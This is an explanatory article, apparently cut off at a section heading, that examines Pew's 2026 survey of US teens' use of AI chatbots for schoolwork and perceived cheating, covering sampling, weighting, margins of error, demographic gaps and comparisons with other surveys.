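# Pew's 2026 survey of US teens on AI chatbots, schoolwork and cheating

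## How Pew surveyed teens about AI chatbots

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, reported that 54% of US teens aged 13 to 17 had used AI chatbots for help with schoolwork. It also found that 59% thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. Pew named ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai as examples in its questions.

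Pew describes itself as a nonpartisan, nonadvocacy "fact tank". It takes no policy positions, and its main funder is its parent body, The Pew Charitable Trusts. Pew published *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) on 24 February 2026, but the teens answered the survey between 25 September and 9 October 2025. That was early in the school year, so a 14-year-old new to high school had spent perhaps a month with the students whose cheating Pew asked about.

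### From 3,516 parents to 1,458 pairs

Pew hired the polling company Ipsos to collect the answers. Ipsos runs KnowledgePanel, a probability panel, which is a standing group of survey takers recruited through random sampling rather than volunteering. Since 2009 Ipsos has recruited them by drawing home addresses from a US Postal Service list; before that it dialed random phone numbers. By one estimate the list covers 98% of the population, though some studies suggest the low 90s. Ipsos gives members internet access, and a device if they need one. A sample of only people who were already online would probably overstate chatbot use.

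Ipsos reached the teens through their parents. It randomly selected 3,516 panel members who had said on an earlier questionnaire that they had a child aged 13 to 17, and emailed them on 25 September. Of these, 2,331 responded. Ipsos checked again that they had a child of the right age and removed 264 who didn't, leaving 2,067 eligible parents.

Each eligible parent answered questions about their teen, and Ipsos asked for permission to contact that teen. If a household had several teens of the right age, Ipsos picked one at random. A household counted only if both the parent and the teen completed the survey in English or Spanish. Qualifying respondents received the equivalent of $10, which Ipsos raised to $40 for non-Hispanic Black panelists to encourage them to respond.

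Most of the eligible households that dropped out did so because the parent did not consent to contact with the teen. This happened in 449 households, about a fifth of those eligible. In another 112 the teen never started the survey, and in 45 the teen started but did not finish. Pew discarded three more cases in which the respondent had skipped at least a third of the questions, which left 1,458 parent-teen pairs. Nine in ten of the teens whose parents consented finished the survey.

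### Weighting

Ipsos oversampled Black and Hispanic families, inviting more of them than their share of the population would call for. An ordinary national sample includes too few Black teens to say much about them separately. This one includes 279, along with 492 Hispanic and 536 White teens. White teens made up only 37% of those surveyed, so a simple average of the answers would give too much weight to Black and Hispanic teens.

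Weighting corrects this by making some respondents count for more than others. In the method notes to a survey about banning TikTok, the Pew Research Center (2023) explains that oversampled groups are "weighted back to reflect their correct proportions in the population". The teen survey was weighted in stages.

1. Each parent received a starting weight that offset their chance of selection. A parent with twice the usual chance of an invitation counts half as much.
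2. A repeated adjustment, known as raking, then shifted the parents' weights until the sample matched government figures for parents of teens. The traits included age and gender, race and ethnicity, region, income, education, household size and language proficiency.
3. Each teen's weight began as the parent's, with a correction for the choice of one teen per household. A teen with one eligible sibling had only a half chance of selection, and so stands for two.
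4. A last round of raking matched the teens to the population of 13- to 17-year-olds who live with their parents.

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), the first report from the same survey, gives one comparison of the sample before and after weighting. Teens who identified with or leaned toward the Republicans made up 38% of the interviews and 43% of the weighted sample. For the Democrats, the shares were 53% and 49%. Pew did not weight on party, so the shift came from weighting on other traits.

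Weighting had a smaller effect on the schoolwork figure. Of the 1,458 teens, 766 said they had used a chatbot for schoolwork, which is 52.5% before weighting, compared with the published 54%. The headline finding therefore depends little on the weighting. But weighting can only correct imbalances in the listed traits or in others closely tied to them. If the families who took part were keener on technology than families of the same income, race and region who did not, weighting would not correct for that difference.

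### A response rate of 1.2%

That worry has some force because so few of the people whom Ipsos originally approached ended up in the survey. McClain and colleagues report three stages. About 8% of those approached for the panel joined it. Of those who joined, 33% were still active when the teen survey began. And 45% of the panelists invited to it completed it, once known ineligible parents are set aside. The cumulative response rate is the product:

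8% × 33% × 45% ≈ 1.2%

On that arithmetic, 1,000 approaches yield 80 panel members, of whom 26 are still active later and 12 complete the survey.

Surveys look far better when pollsters quote only the response rate for the last stage. *Response Rate Transparency in Panels*, from NORC, a research organization that runs a competing panel, gives an example in which 60% of invited panelists complete a survey but the cumulative rate across all stages is 1.08%. In the TikTok survey of Pew's own adult panel, 92% of the sampled panelists responded, but the cumulative rate was 3%. The teen survey had a somewhat lower cumulative rate than Pew's usual surveys, which is unsurprising because two people in each household had to finish it.

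A low rate is not itself a bias. For a simple average, the bias from nonresponse is

(1 − response rate) × (average among respondents − average among nonrespondents)

If respondents and nonrespondents use chatbots equally, the response rate makes no difference. Suppose, though, that 54% of respondents had used chatbots for schoolwork but only 50% of nonrespondents had. The survey would overestimate use by 1.2 points at a 70% response rate, and by almost four points at a 1.2% response rate. A low response rate doesn't create a difference between the two groups, but nearly all of any existing difference ends up in the estimate, except what weighting removes.

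Researchers have to check for such a difference question by question, against a figure known to be reliable. The Pew Research Center did this for telephone polls by comparing their results on 13 demographic, lifestyle and health questions with those of federal surveys that have high response rates. The polls were as accurate on average in 2016 as in 2012. The same research found that people who take part in polls vote more often than people who are less likely to take part, so the difference can be a real problem on one subject and a slight one on others.

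Random recruitment also seems to improve accuracy, even when most people decline to take part. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three probability panels with three samples of volunteers, using the same questionnaire for all 29,937 US adults surveyed in summer 2021. The average error was about twice as large in the volunteer samples.

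Both checks covered only adults, and neither involved AI. There is no census of teenage chatbot use to compare with the 54%. The method is among the better ones available for a national poll, but a bias of a few points in either direction would still be hard to detect.

### The margin of error

Pew gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3.3 percentage points for the full sample, at 95% confidence, to account for chance in who was drawn. If Pew repeated the survey many times in the same way, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 3.3 points of the figure it would get by surveying the whole population it samples.

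In a simple random sample, everyone has the same chance of selection and counts equally. The margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is then 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Pollsters normally calculate the overall margin with *p* at one half, where it is widest. For 1,458 people, that gives 0.98/√1,458, or about 2.6 percentage points.

The gap between 2.6 and 3.3 is the price of the design. When some respondents count for more than others, the average rests more heavily on fewer people and becomes less stable. Running the formula backward gives the size of simple random sample that would have a margin of 3.3 points: (0.98/0.033)², or roughly 880. In precision, then, Pew's 1,458 interviews are worth about 880 simple random ones. (Pew rounds its margins, so anything from about 855 to 910 would fit.)

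The range for the schoolwork figure is therefore about 51% to 57%, which narrowly supports the description "just over half." Smaller groups have wider margins: 4.9 points for White teens, 6.1 for Hispanic teens and 7.8 for Black teens. The 279 interviews with Black teens give only about as much precision as a simple random sample of 160. Comparing two groups combines the uncertainty of both, so when the shares are near one half, a gap of less than about nine points between Black and White teens could plausibly be due to sampling chance.

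The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from surveying a sample of teens. Leading questions, misunderstood words and answers that aren't fully truthful can also skew the results.

### Who answered which question

Pew published its questions in a topline, a document that gives each question's exact wording, who received it and the share who chose each answer. Pew first asked all 1,458 teens how much they had heard about AI chatbots. It then asked only the 1,380 who had heard a lot or a little whether they ever use one. The 894 who said yes saw a list of purposes that included schoolwork, and the 766 who picked schoolwork received further questions about it.

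Each percentage is therefore a share of a particular group, called its base. For most of these questions, Pew published two percentages, one based on the teens who were asked the question and one based on all teens.

| Answer | Who received the question | Number | Share of those asked | Share of all teens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard of AI chatbots | All teens | 1,458 | 95% | 95% |
| Ever uses one | Teens who had heard of them | 1,380 | 67% | 64% |
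| Has used one for schoolwork | Teens who use them | 894 | 85% | 54% |
| Does all or most schoolwork with one | Teens who had used them for schoolwork | 766 | 19% | 10% |
| Thinks students at their school use them to cheat at least somewhat often | Teens who had heard of them and are not homeschooled | 1,256 | 67% | 59% |

Multiplying the percentages from the successive questions gives the headline figure of about 54% (95% × 67% × 85%). Reports that 85% or 54% "have used chatbots for schoolwork" could seem to conflict, but both are correct, because the 85% is of teens who use chatbots and the 54% is of all teens. Likewise, the share who do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help is nearly one in five or one in ten, depending on which teens are counted.

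Using the larger base doesn't distort the results on chatbot use, since a teen who has never heard of chatbots has presumably not done homework with one. But Pew did not ask the cheating question of homeschooled teens or those who had heard nothing about chatbots, who together make up 12% of the total. Those teens are included in the base of the 59% even though they gave no view.

The second gate question asks in the present tense whether a teen "ever" uses a chatbot, while the list of purposes asks whether the teen has *ever used* one for each. A teen who tried ChatGPT on an essay the year before and then stopped using chatbots could truthfully answer no to the gate question, and Pew would count that teen as not having used a chatbot for schoolwork. The 54% figure may therefore be slightly low, though Pew published nothing that would show by how much.

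Before the cheating question, teens who had used chatbots for schoolwork answered questions about how much of their own work they did that way, which tasks they used chatbots for and how helpful they found them. Other teens skipped those questions. Thinking about their own habits first might well also have influenced teens' guesses about everyone else's, but as far as the topline shows, Pew didn't give any group the questions in a different order, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

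### Parents in the way, and questions held back

Ipsos reached teens through a parent, so the results describe teens who live with their parents and whose parents let them answer. Teens in foster care, for instance, may not be represented. The 449 refusals are the larger concern. Parents who keep their children out of surveys may also be stricter about chatbots, in which case the survey overstates use, or they may just be busy. As a rough estimate, if the teens behind those refusals used chatbots for schoolwork at a rate ten points below the teens who took part, including them would lower the overall figure by a little over two points.

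Parental control of this kind is normal in research on minors. According to the *AmeriSpeak Teen Panel Technical Overview*, NORC can invite teen panel members directly, but it still notifies their parents of each new survey and requires parental consent when the topic is sensitive.

The teens filled in the questionnaire themselves, online, with no interviewer. McClain and colleagues do not say whether a parent was in the room or could see the screen, so it is hard to assess how private the answers were. The parent had just answered questions about the same teen, including whether the teen used chatbots and whether schoolwork was an acceptable use. A teen with that parent close by might play down their own use. This is less of a concern for the cheating question, which is about other students and does not require teens to admit anything about themselves.

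Pew also released the survey results in stages. In its toplines, Pew uses the line "additional questions held" to mark where it has left out questions whose results it had not yet published. The December topline from Faverio and Sidoti contains such marks but no questions about schoolwork or cheating, although Pew had asked about both and published the results in February. In January, the Pew Research Center (2026) published teens' views on banning cellphones in school, with held questions before and after. Pew Research Center's *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* followed in April. The topline that the Pew Research Center (2026) issued with it adds many questions about social media and none about AI, and also marks held questions.

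In the February topline, one held question comes directly before the question about cheating. It may be the item on what kind of school the teen attends, which Pew needed in order to exclude homeschooled teens but did not print. It may equally be a question about AI at school. None of the four toplines contains a question about whether teens themselves cheat with chatbots or which uses they regard as cheating, but such questions may be among those still held.

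## How many teens use chatbots for schoolwork, and for what

Pew found that 64% of US teens say they "ever use" an AI chatbot. Faverio and Sidoti report that 59% of all teens use ChatGPT, compared with 23% for Google's Gemini, 20% for Meta AI and 14% for Microsoft's Copilot.

Pew then asked the chatbot users, "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" and listed eight purposes in random order. They could say yes to as many as applied.

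| Purpose | Share of chatbot users | Share of all teens |
|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 89% | 57% |
| Get help with schoolwork | 85% | 54% |
| Fun or entertainment | 74% | 47% |
| Summarize an article, book or video | 65% | 42% |
| Create or edit images or videos | 59% | 38% |
| Get news | 30% | 19% |
| Casual conversation | 25% | 16% |
| Get emotional support or advice | 18% | 12% |

The purposes overlap. A teen who asks ChatGPT about the causes of the First World War for a history assignment could report both searching for information and getting help with schoolwork. At least 74% of chatbot users must have done both, because 89% and 85% add up to 174%, which is 74 points over 100%.

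Most teens who use chatbots have used them for schoolwork. About 45% of all teens have not used one for schoolwork, made up of 36% who don't use chatbots at all and 9% who use them only for other things.

### From users to all teens

Of the teens who use chatbots, 85% have used one for schoolwork, which is 54% of all teens. The follow-up percentages about schoolwork are shares of that 54%. Among these teens, 79% have used a chatbot for math, or about 43% of all teens (79% × 54%), and 19% do all or most of their schoolwork with one, or about 10% of all teens (19% × 54%).

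In *Are Teens Just Using AI to Cheat?*, an Education Week article, Prothero (2026) reports that 54% of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, 48% for research, 43% for math and 35% for editing. All four figures are shares of all teens. A reader could mistake the 48% for a share of the 54% and conclude that only about a quarter of teens had researched a topic with a chatbot for school. It is just as easy to overstate the figures. Reporting that 79% of teens use chatbots for math nearly doubles the real figure of 43%.

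### Research, math and editing

Pew asked the 766 teens who had used chatbots for schoolwork about only three tasks. Of these teens, 89% had used a chatbot for help researching a topic (48% of all teens), 79% for help solving a math problem (43% of all teens) and 64% for help editing something they wrote (35% of all teens).

The three shares add up to 232%, so the average teen in that group had used a chatbot for 2.3 of the three tasks. If nobody had used one for more than two tasks, the total could not have exceeded 200%, so at least 32% of the group, or one in six of all teens, had used one for all three. McClain and colleagues did not publish the exact overlap, but many teens clearly use chatbots for both math and writing.

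Each task covers very different kinds of help. Editing could mean correcting the commas in a finished essay or rewriting it paragraph by paragraph. Help with a math problem could be an explanation of the method or just the answer, and a teen would answer yes to Pew's item on math in either case. Even someone watching may struggle to tell how much the chatbot contributed. Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, a youth and technology research and advocacy organization, described to Prothero how his teenage son worked on a math problem with ChatGPT. The chatbot broke the solution into steps, as a tutor might, but it may also have been spoon-feeding him. Robb said he could not tell how the support it gave compared with what his son needed.

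Pew found that 42% of all teens have used chatbots for summarizing, just below the share who have used them for math. Pew listed summarizing among general purposes, separately from the three school tasks, and didn't mention school. A teen might have summarized an assigned novel or a video review of a game. At least half of chatbot users have both summarized something and had help with schoolwork, but not necessarily at the same time. Adding the 42% to the figures for the school tasks wouldn't give a meaningful total, because many teens would be counted more than once.

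None of the published questions covers having a chatbot write an essay. The New York Times noted that Pew did not ask whether students had used chatbots to write essays or generate other assignments, the kind of cheating that teachers across the country have warned about. The Times article also ran in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, as *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*. An earlier Pew survey asked whether using ChatGPT to write essays was acceptable, but not whether teens had done it.

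Teens who have had a chatbot write an essay are probably included in the 54%, because many of them would call that help with schoolwork. They may also have said yes to researching a topic or editing. The number of these teens can't be estimated from the published answers.

### How much schoolwork, and how helpful

Pew also asked teens who had used chatbots for schoolwork how much of it they do "with the help of" one.

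| Amount of schoolwork | Share of those who have used chatbots for it | Share of all teens |
|---|---|---|
| All or almost all | 5% | 3% |
| Most | 14% | 7% |
| Some | 39% | 21% |
| A little | 42% | 23% |
| None | Not offered | 45% |

Pew combines the first two rows to report that one in ten teens do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. The full sample's margin of error is equivalent to that of a simple random sample of about 880 teens. If the same holds for this figure, the margin of error on the 10% is about two points either way.

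In the fall of 2025, 54% of teens had used a chatbot for schoolwork, so the headline that more than half have done so is correct. But that figure better indicates how widely chatbots have spread than how much teens rely on them. Only 31% did at least "some" of their schoolwork with a chatbot, and 68% did little or none.

Even "a little" may overstate some teens' use. Pew did not offer "none" as an answer because it asked only teens who had already said they had used a chatbot for schoolwork. A teen who tried one on a single worksheet a year earlier, and has since used chatbots only for fun, would have had to choose "a little" or leave the question blank, which virtually nobody did. The 23% therefore includes both light but regular users and teens who may have stopped.

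The order of the answers may have slightly raised the figure for heavy use. Pew rotated the answers to the question on helpfulness, so some teens saw them from best to worst and others from worst to best. The topline has no such instruction for the question on amount, which suggests that every teen saw "all or almost all" first. People answering questionnaires on a screen sometimes favor the answers near the top.

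Pew asked teens, "how helpful have artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots been for completing your schoolwork?" Of all teens, 26% answered extremely or very helpful, 25% somewhat helpful and 3% not too or not at all helpful. Another 45% had not used chatbots for schoolwork. Among those who had, 47% chose one of the top two ratings and 6% chose one of the bottom two.

There were so few bad ratings partly because Pew would not have put the question to teens who had found chatbots useless and stopped using them. The word "completing" also matters, because a chatbot that provides a correct answer to copy is very helpful for completing a worksheet, whether or not the student learns anything.

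### How often, how much and with whose permission

Teens who have "ever used" a chatbot for schoolwork may have done so once or every evening. Pew asked how often teens use chatbots overall, but not how often they use them for schoolwork. Faverio and Sidoti report that 28% of all teens use one at least daily, 18% several times a week and 18% less often. So at most 28% of teens use a chatbot for schoolwork every day, and probably fewer do, because some daily users will be using one for entertainment or conversation instead. Since only 46% use chatbots for any purpose at least several times a week, at least 8% of teens must have used one for schoolwork but use chatbots less often than that.

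Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports how often teens use AI for schoolwork. The polling company SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for it in March 2026. Among 13- to 15-year-olds who use AI, 91% had used it for help with schoolwork, but 50% did so at least once a week and 24% daily. Among 16- and 17-year-olds who use AI, the shares were 94%, 60% and 30%. So between a third and a half of the teens who use AI for schoolwork do so less than once a week. These figures can't be applied directly to Pew's 54%, because SSRS asked about AI of any type, including Google's summaries above search results and writing assistants such as Grammarly. If the pattern were the same for chatbots, roughly a third of all teens would be using one for schoolwork in a typical week.

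The phrase "with the help of" covers any contribution from the chatbot, however small. By Pew's measure, a student who does every assignment alone and then has ChatGPT check the answers does all of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while a student who hands in one essay written entirely by ChatGPT but writes nearly everything else unaided does only a little. Pew found that 10% of teens do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, but that isn't a measure of how many let chatbots do their work.

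Common Sense Media came closer to the division of labor in a second survey, which NORC conducted among 1,017 teens in April and May 2026. Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026) gives the ways in which teens who use AI for schoolwork said they use it. They could choose more than one:

- 25% get an answer and use it as it is.
- 31% get an answer and rewrite it to sound like them.
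- 35% get an answer and fix or improve it using what they know.
- 45% get initial ideas or brainstorm how to start.
- 43% check their answer after finishing.
- 40% get feedback on an answer they have written.

In total, 63% chose at least one of the three ways of getting an answer, and 77% chose at least one of the other three, so at least 40% do both. A teen may copy an answer on one assignment and ask for feedback on another, so it makes little sense to divide students into those who cheat with AI and those who study with it.

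In Common Sense Media's chart, the 63% is a share of teens who use AI *for schoolwork*, although the organization headlines it as a share of "teens who use AI". Teens who use AI for schoolwork are 70% of all teens, so the 63% is about 44% of all teens, and the 25% who use an answer as it is are about one in six.

Common Sense Media argues that even a student who improves an answer has handed over the work of arriving at it. That is fair when the point of a problem is to find the answer, but less so when the answer is one fact in a longer piece of work. The survey did not measure how often teens do each of these things or how large the tasks were, so a student who once copied a single answer could count the same as one who copies every night.

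Pew's published results on use also don't show whether teens had permission. A teen who researched a topic with ChatGPT would give Pew the same answer whether the teacher had assigned it or forbidden it. In the NORC survey, 33% of teens said that their school allows AI and that they understand the rules, while 23% said that their school bans it. Another 35% did not know or understand the rules, and 9% said that their school didn't seem to have any. In the same survey, 28% said that the rules vary a lot by teacher. A student in that position could be allowed to use a chatbot in history but not in English, and couldn't report the difference in a single answer about "schoolwork".

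Some teens get around restrictions. Among teens who use AI for schoolwork, 44% told NORC that their school's network or a school device had blocked an AI tool, and 59% of those teens had switched to a personal device to reach it. That is about a quarter of all teens who use AI for schoolwork. Not all of them were necessarily breaking a rule about their assignments, because a school may block a chatbot on its network for privacy reasons while a teacher is happy for students to use it at home.

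## Differences by race and income, and between teens and parents

Black and Hispanic teens are more likely than White teens to use chatbots for schoolwork, and about three times as likely to do most of their schoolwork with them. The table takes the shares of teens who use chatbots at all from Faverio and Sidoti, and the other figures from Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI*.

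| Share of all teens in each group | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots at all | 69% | 68% | 58% |
| Have used them for schoolwork | 60% | 62% | 49% |
| Do all or most schoolwork with them | 18% | 16% | 6% |
| Find them extremely or very helpful for schoolwork | 38% | 32% | 22% |

Pew's Black and White groups include only non-Hispanic teens who reported a single race, while Hispanic teens can be of any race. The sample had too few Asian teens for separate figures, though their answers count toward the national totals.

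Most of the gap in using chatbots for schoolwork comes from the gap in using chatbots at all. Among teens who have used a chatbot, 84% of White teens, 87% of Black teens and 91% of Hispanic teens have used one for schoolwork (the second row divided by the first). The groups differ much more in how heavily they use chatbots for schoolwork. Of the teens who have used one for schoolwork, about 12% of White teens do all or most of their work with one, compared with 30% of Black teens and 26% of Hispanic teens.

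Common Sense Media found a similar pattern in its March 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds. Overall AI use was similar across racial groups, but 55% of Latino and 53% of Black AI users turned to it for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 44% of White users.

Boys and girls use chatbots at almost the same rate (63% and 64%) and generally for the same tasks. But 41% of boys expect AI to have a positive effect on their own lives over the next 20 years, compared with 30% of girls.

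### Which gaps are larger than chance

Heavy use is also more common in lower-income households. In households earning less than $30,000 a year, 20% of teens do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 15% in households earning $30,000 to $74,999 and 7% in those earning $75,000 or more.

A difference is statistically significant when it is too large to put down readily to chance in who was sampled. McClain and colleagues give margins of error of 7.9 points for the lowest income group, 5.9 for the middle and 4.2 for the highest. Like the overall margin, those are for percentages near 50%, so the margin for a share *p* is roughly

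published margin × 2√(*p*(1 − *p*))

For the 20% in the lowest group, that gives 7.9 × 0.80, or 6.3 points. For the 7% in the highest group, it gives 4.2 × 0.51, or 2.1 points. The margin for the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(6.3² + 2.1²) ≈ 6.7

The gap is therefore 13 points, give or take about 7, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. The gap between 20% and 15% is 5 points, give or take almost 8, so it could easily be chance. The same calculation works for the other comparisons.

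| Comparison | Gap in points | Margin of the gap | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or most schoolwork: under $30,000 vs. $75,000 or more | 13 | ±7 | Yes |
| All or most schoolwork: under $30,000 vs. $30,000–$74,999 | 5 | ±8 | No |
| All or most schoolwork: $30,000–$74,999 vs. $75,000 or more | 8 | ±5 | Yes |
| All or most schoolwork: Black vs. White | 12 | ±6 | Yes |
| All or most schoolwork: Hispanic vs. White | 10 | ±5 | Yes |
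| Any schoolwork: Black vs. White | 11 | ±9 | Yes |
| Any schoolwork: Hispanic vs. White | 13 | ±8 | Yes |
| Extremely or very helpful: Black vs. Hispanic | 6 | ±9 | No |

These are approximations from rounded figures, but they agree with Pew's descriptions of the gaps. Pew describes the shares in the two lower income groups as similar, and also the helpfulness ratings from Black and Hispanic respondents.

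The gap between Black and White teens in using chatbots for schoolwork at all is statistically significant, but it could plausibly be as small as 2 points or as large as 20. The data support a divide in heavy use at a household income of $75,000, but not a steady rise as income falls.

### Fewer users, but heavier ones

Overall chatbot use, by contrast, rises with household income. Faverio and Sidoti report that 56% of teens in the lowest income group use chatbots, compared with 60% in the middle and 66% in the highest. The 10-point difference between the lowest and highest groups is only just statistically significant. ChatGPT use also rises with income, from 52% of teens in households earning less than $75,000 to 62% of those in households earning $75,000 or more.

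Teens in poorer households are less likely to use a chatbot, but those who do are far more likely to rely on it heavily for schoolwork. Heavy schoolwork users make up about 36% of chatbot users in the lowest income group (20 ÷ 56) and 11% in the highest (7 ÷ 66).

Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*, based on 1,391 teens surveyed in fall 2024, found no difference by income. But that survey question covered only ChatGPT and asked only whether teens had used it for schoolwork, while the 2025 income gap is in how much of their schoolwork teens do with chatbots. McClain and colleagues did not publish an income breakdown for having used a chatbot for schoolwork at all, so it is unclear whether the gap in heavy use is new or Pew hadn't previously asked a question that would reveal it.

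The racial gap appeared between 2023 and 2024. In 2023, about the same share of each group had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, at 13% of Black teens and 11% each of Hispanic and White teens. By 2024 the figures were 31% for both Black and Hispanic teens and 22% for White teens. Greater awareness among Black and Hispanic teens can't explain the gap, because White teens were the most likely to have heard of ChatGPT in 2024 (83%, against 73% of Black and 74% of Hispanic teens).

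### Why the groups might differ

Pew's researchers are cautious about explaining these differences. Michelle Faverio told TechCrunch, as quoted by Dataconomy, that it is "tough to speculate about the reasons" for the racial differences. Monica Anderson, who directs Pew's internet and technology research, said much the same about income in a podcast from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. She and Turner Lee discussed several possible causes in that podcast, *Teens are using AI—but not how we think* (Turner Lee and Anderson, 2026).

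One possible explanation is unequal access to other help. José Luis Vilson, who heads EduColor, a nonprofit that supports students of color, told Word In Black (2026) that White and affluent students have more access to tutoring, while others have a chatbot. TheGrio (2026) points to crowded classrooms and underfunded schools. This would fit the high ratings for helpfulness, since a chatbot is more useful to a student who has nobody else to ask. But neither article offers data connecting a lack of tutors or school resources to chatbot use, and Pew published no question about tutors or school resources.

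Anderson also said that household income does not drive the racial difference in schoolwork use. This is evidence against the simplest version of the tutoring argument, that Black and Hispanic teens use chatbots more because their families have less money for tutors. Schools could still contribute to the difference, because families with the same income may live in districts with very different resources.

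The published figures also suggest that income alone doesn't explain heavy use. If it did, the rate among White teens would be a weighted average of the rates in the three income groups (20%, 15% and 7%), so it would be at least 7%. It is 6%, even though many White teens live in households earning less than $75,000. Sampling error makes this comparison uncertain, but the result is consistent with what Anderson said.

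Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings, suggested that affluent parents can pay for other activities for their children, and may teach them about AI because they encounter it at work. She also wondered whether some studies miss richer students because those students use paid tools. That is unlikely to explain Pew's result, because Pew didn't distinguish between free and paid chatbots in its questions.

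Students who find schoolwork hard may also use chatbots more. Among AI users in the Common Sense Media survey, 56% of those who had a hard time staying focused on assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of the rest. The gap was similar between those who struggled with math and those who didn't (55% and 46%). Difficulty with schoolwork could contribute to the income gap if poorer students struggle more often, but it's also possible that relying on AI makes unaided work harder.

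Anderson prefers to compare these differences with those in teens' overall use of technology. In the same 2025 survey, 55% of Black and 52% of Hispanic teens said they were online almost constantly, compared with 27% of White teens. The shares were 54%, 49% and 35% from the lowest income group to the highest. Both patterns resemble those for heavy chatbot use for schoolwork, and a teen who is always online has constant access to a chatbot. This explanation is the best documented, but it doesn't explain why some teens are online so much more than others.

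Age differences can't explain much of the racial gap in chatbot use. Faverio and Sidoti found that 68% of 15- to 17-year-olds use chatbots, compared with 57% of 13- and 14-year-olds. Even if 70% of one racial group were in the older band and only 50% of another, their overall use would differ by only about two points (20% of the 11-point difference between the age groups).

Pew's tables compare teens by one trait at a time, so they cannot separate these explanations. That would require, for example, comparing Black and White teens with similar incomes, schools and access to tutors, and the sample is small for that. Splitting the 279 Black teens evenly among three income groups would leave 93 in each, with a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. The small sample also limits Anderson's check on income, and Pew has not published the figures behind that check.

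None of this shows that one group cheats more than another. Turner Lee warned that Black and Hispanic students get "another mark on their backs" when people link AI with cheating. According to Axios' *Teens embrace genAI, but parents are out of the loop* (2024), Black teens were more than twice as likely as White or Latino teens to say that a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated.

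### What parents know

Pew asked a parent of each teen whether, as far as they knew, the teen ever used AI chatbots. Of all parents, 51% said yes, 18% said no, 28% were not sure and 4% had not heard of chatbots. Of the teens, 64% said they used chatbots.

Angelo (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* that some teens are "shielding" their use from their parents. Pew's published questions don't cover concealment, and a parent may be unaware because the subject never came up. Anderson told Angelo that no such mismatch exists for social media, and attributed much of the gap to how new chatbots are.

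The 13-point difference between 64% and 51% is also not the share of families in which parent and teen disagree. It is a difference between two totals, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Two imaginary sets of 100 families show how:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Teen uses chatbots and parent says so | 51 | 40 |
| Teen uses chatbots but parent does not say so | 13 | 24 |
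| Teen does not use chatbots but parent says they do | 0 | 11 |
| Teen does not use chatbots and parent does not say they do | 36 | 25 |

In both sets, 64 teens use chatbots and 51 parents say their teen does. But the parent's answer differs from the teen's in 13 families in the first set and 35 in the second.

Based on Pew's totals, the share of families in which the teen uses chatbots but the parent does not say so could be from 13% to 49%. Between 23% and 80% of the teens who use chatbots could have a parent who says they do. Pew interviewed both the teen and the parent in each pair, so it could count the mismatches directly, but it has not published that count.

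An earlier survey, for Common Sense Media's *New Report Shows Students Are Embracing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covered 1,045 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds and their own children. Among parents whose teen reported using generative AI, 37% thought their child had used it. Deseret News (2024) reports that another 23% wrongly thought their child had not, and 39% were unsure. Since seven in ten teens had used generative AI, roughly 44% of all families had a teen who used it and a parent who didn't know.

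That figure can't be applied to Pew's survey, because Common Sense Media counted search engines with AI-generated results, which parents can easily overlook, and published its results a year before Pew's fieldwork. But it shows that the number of parents who don't know can be far larger than a gap in totals suggests. Schools had done little to help parents, 83% of whom said they had received no communication from schools about generative AI.

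### What parents would accept

McClain and colleagues found that 58% of parents would be okay with their teen getting help with schoolwork from chatbots, 23% would not and 15% were unsure; the remaining 4% had not heard of chatbots. More parents would accept their teen using chatbots to search for information (79%) or summarize an article, book or video (64%), but only 18% would accept their use for emotional support or advice. Parents can accept particular uses and still have doubts about AI as a whole. Common Sense Media reports that they are less optimistic about AI than their children are.

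The question about schoolwork was as broad for parents as for teens. A parent who said yes might have been thinking of a chatbot explaining a chemistry problem, and might object strongly to ChatGPT writing an essay. The answers also can't be compared family by family. In the survey, 54% of teens had used chatbots for schoolwork and 23% of parents would not accept it, so the share of families in which a teen has done what the parent opposes could be anything from zero to 23%.

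Parents' approval of chatbot help with schoolwork hardly varies with income. It is 59% in the lowest income group, 55% in the middle and 59% in the highest, so more permissive parents are unlikely to explain heavier use among poorer teens. Approval varies more by race, with 66% of Black, 60% of Hispanic and 54% of White parents approving. The gap between Black and White parents is 12 points, give or take about 9, and Black teens also use chatbots more than White teens do.

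Just over half of parents (54%) said they ever talk with their teen about chatbots, and 42% said they do not. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* got this backward, reporting that only four in ten parents do. These conversations are less common in households earning under $30,000 (43%) than in those earning $75,000 or more (56%). Parents in the lowest income group were also less likely than those in the highest to say that their teen uses chatbots (42% against 54%). Their answers are at least partly accurate, since fewer teens in the lowest income group use chatbots.

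## How use has changed since 2023, and what other surveys find

In Pew's fall surveys, the share of teens who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork was 13% in 2023 and 26% in 2024. In 2025 Pew asked about AI chatbots in general, and 54% had used them for schoolwork. Small (2026), in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*, described the 54% as "double the rate from just one year ago", although the earlier figure covers only ChatGPT. The Star also put the 26% next to the 54%, but specified that the 26% was for ChatGPT.

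### From 13% to 26%

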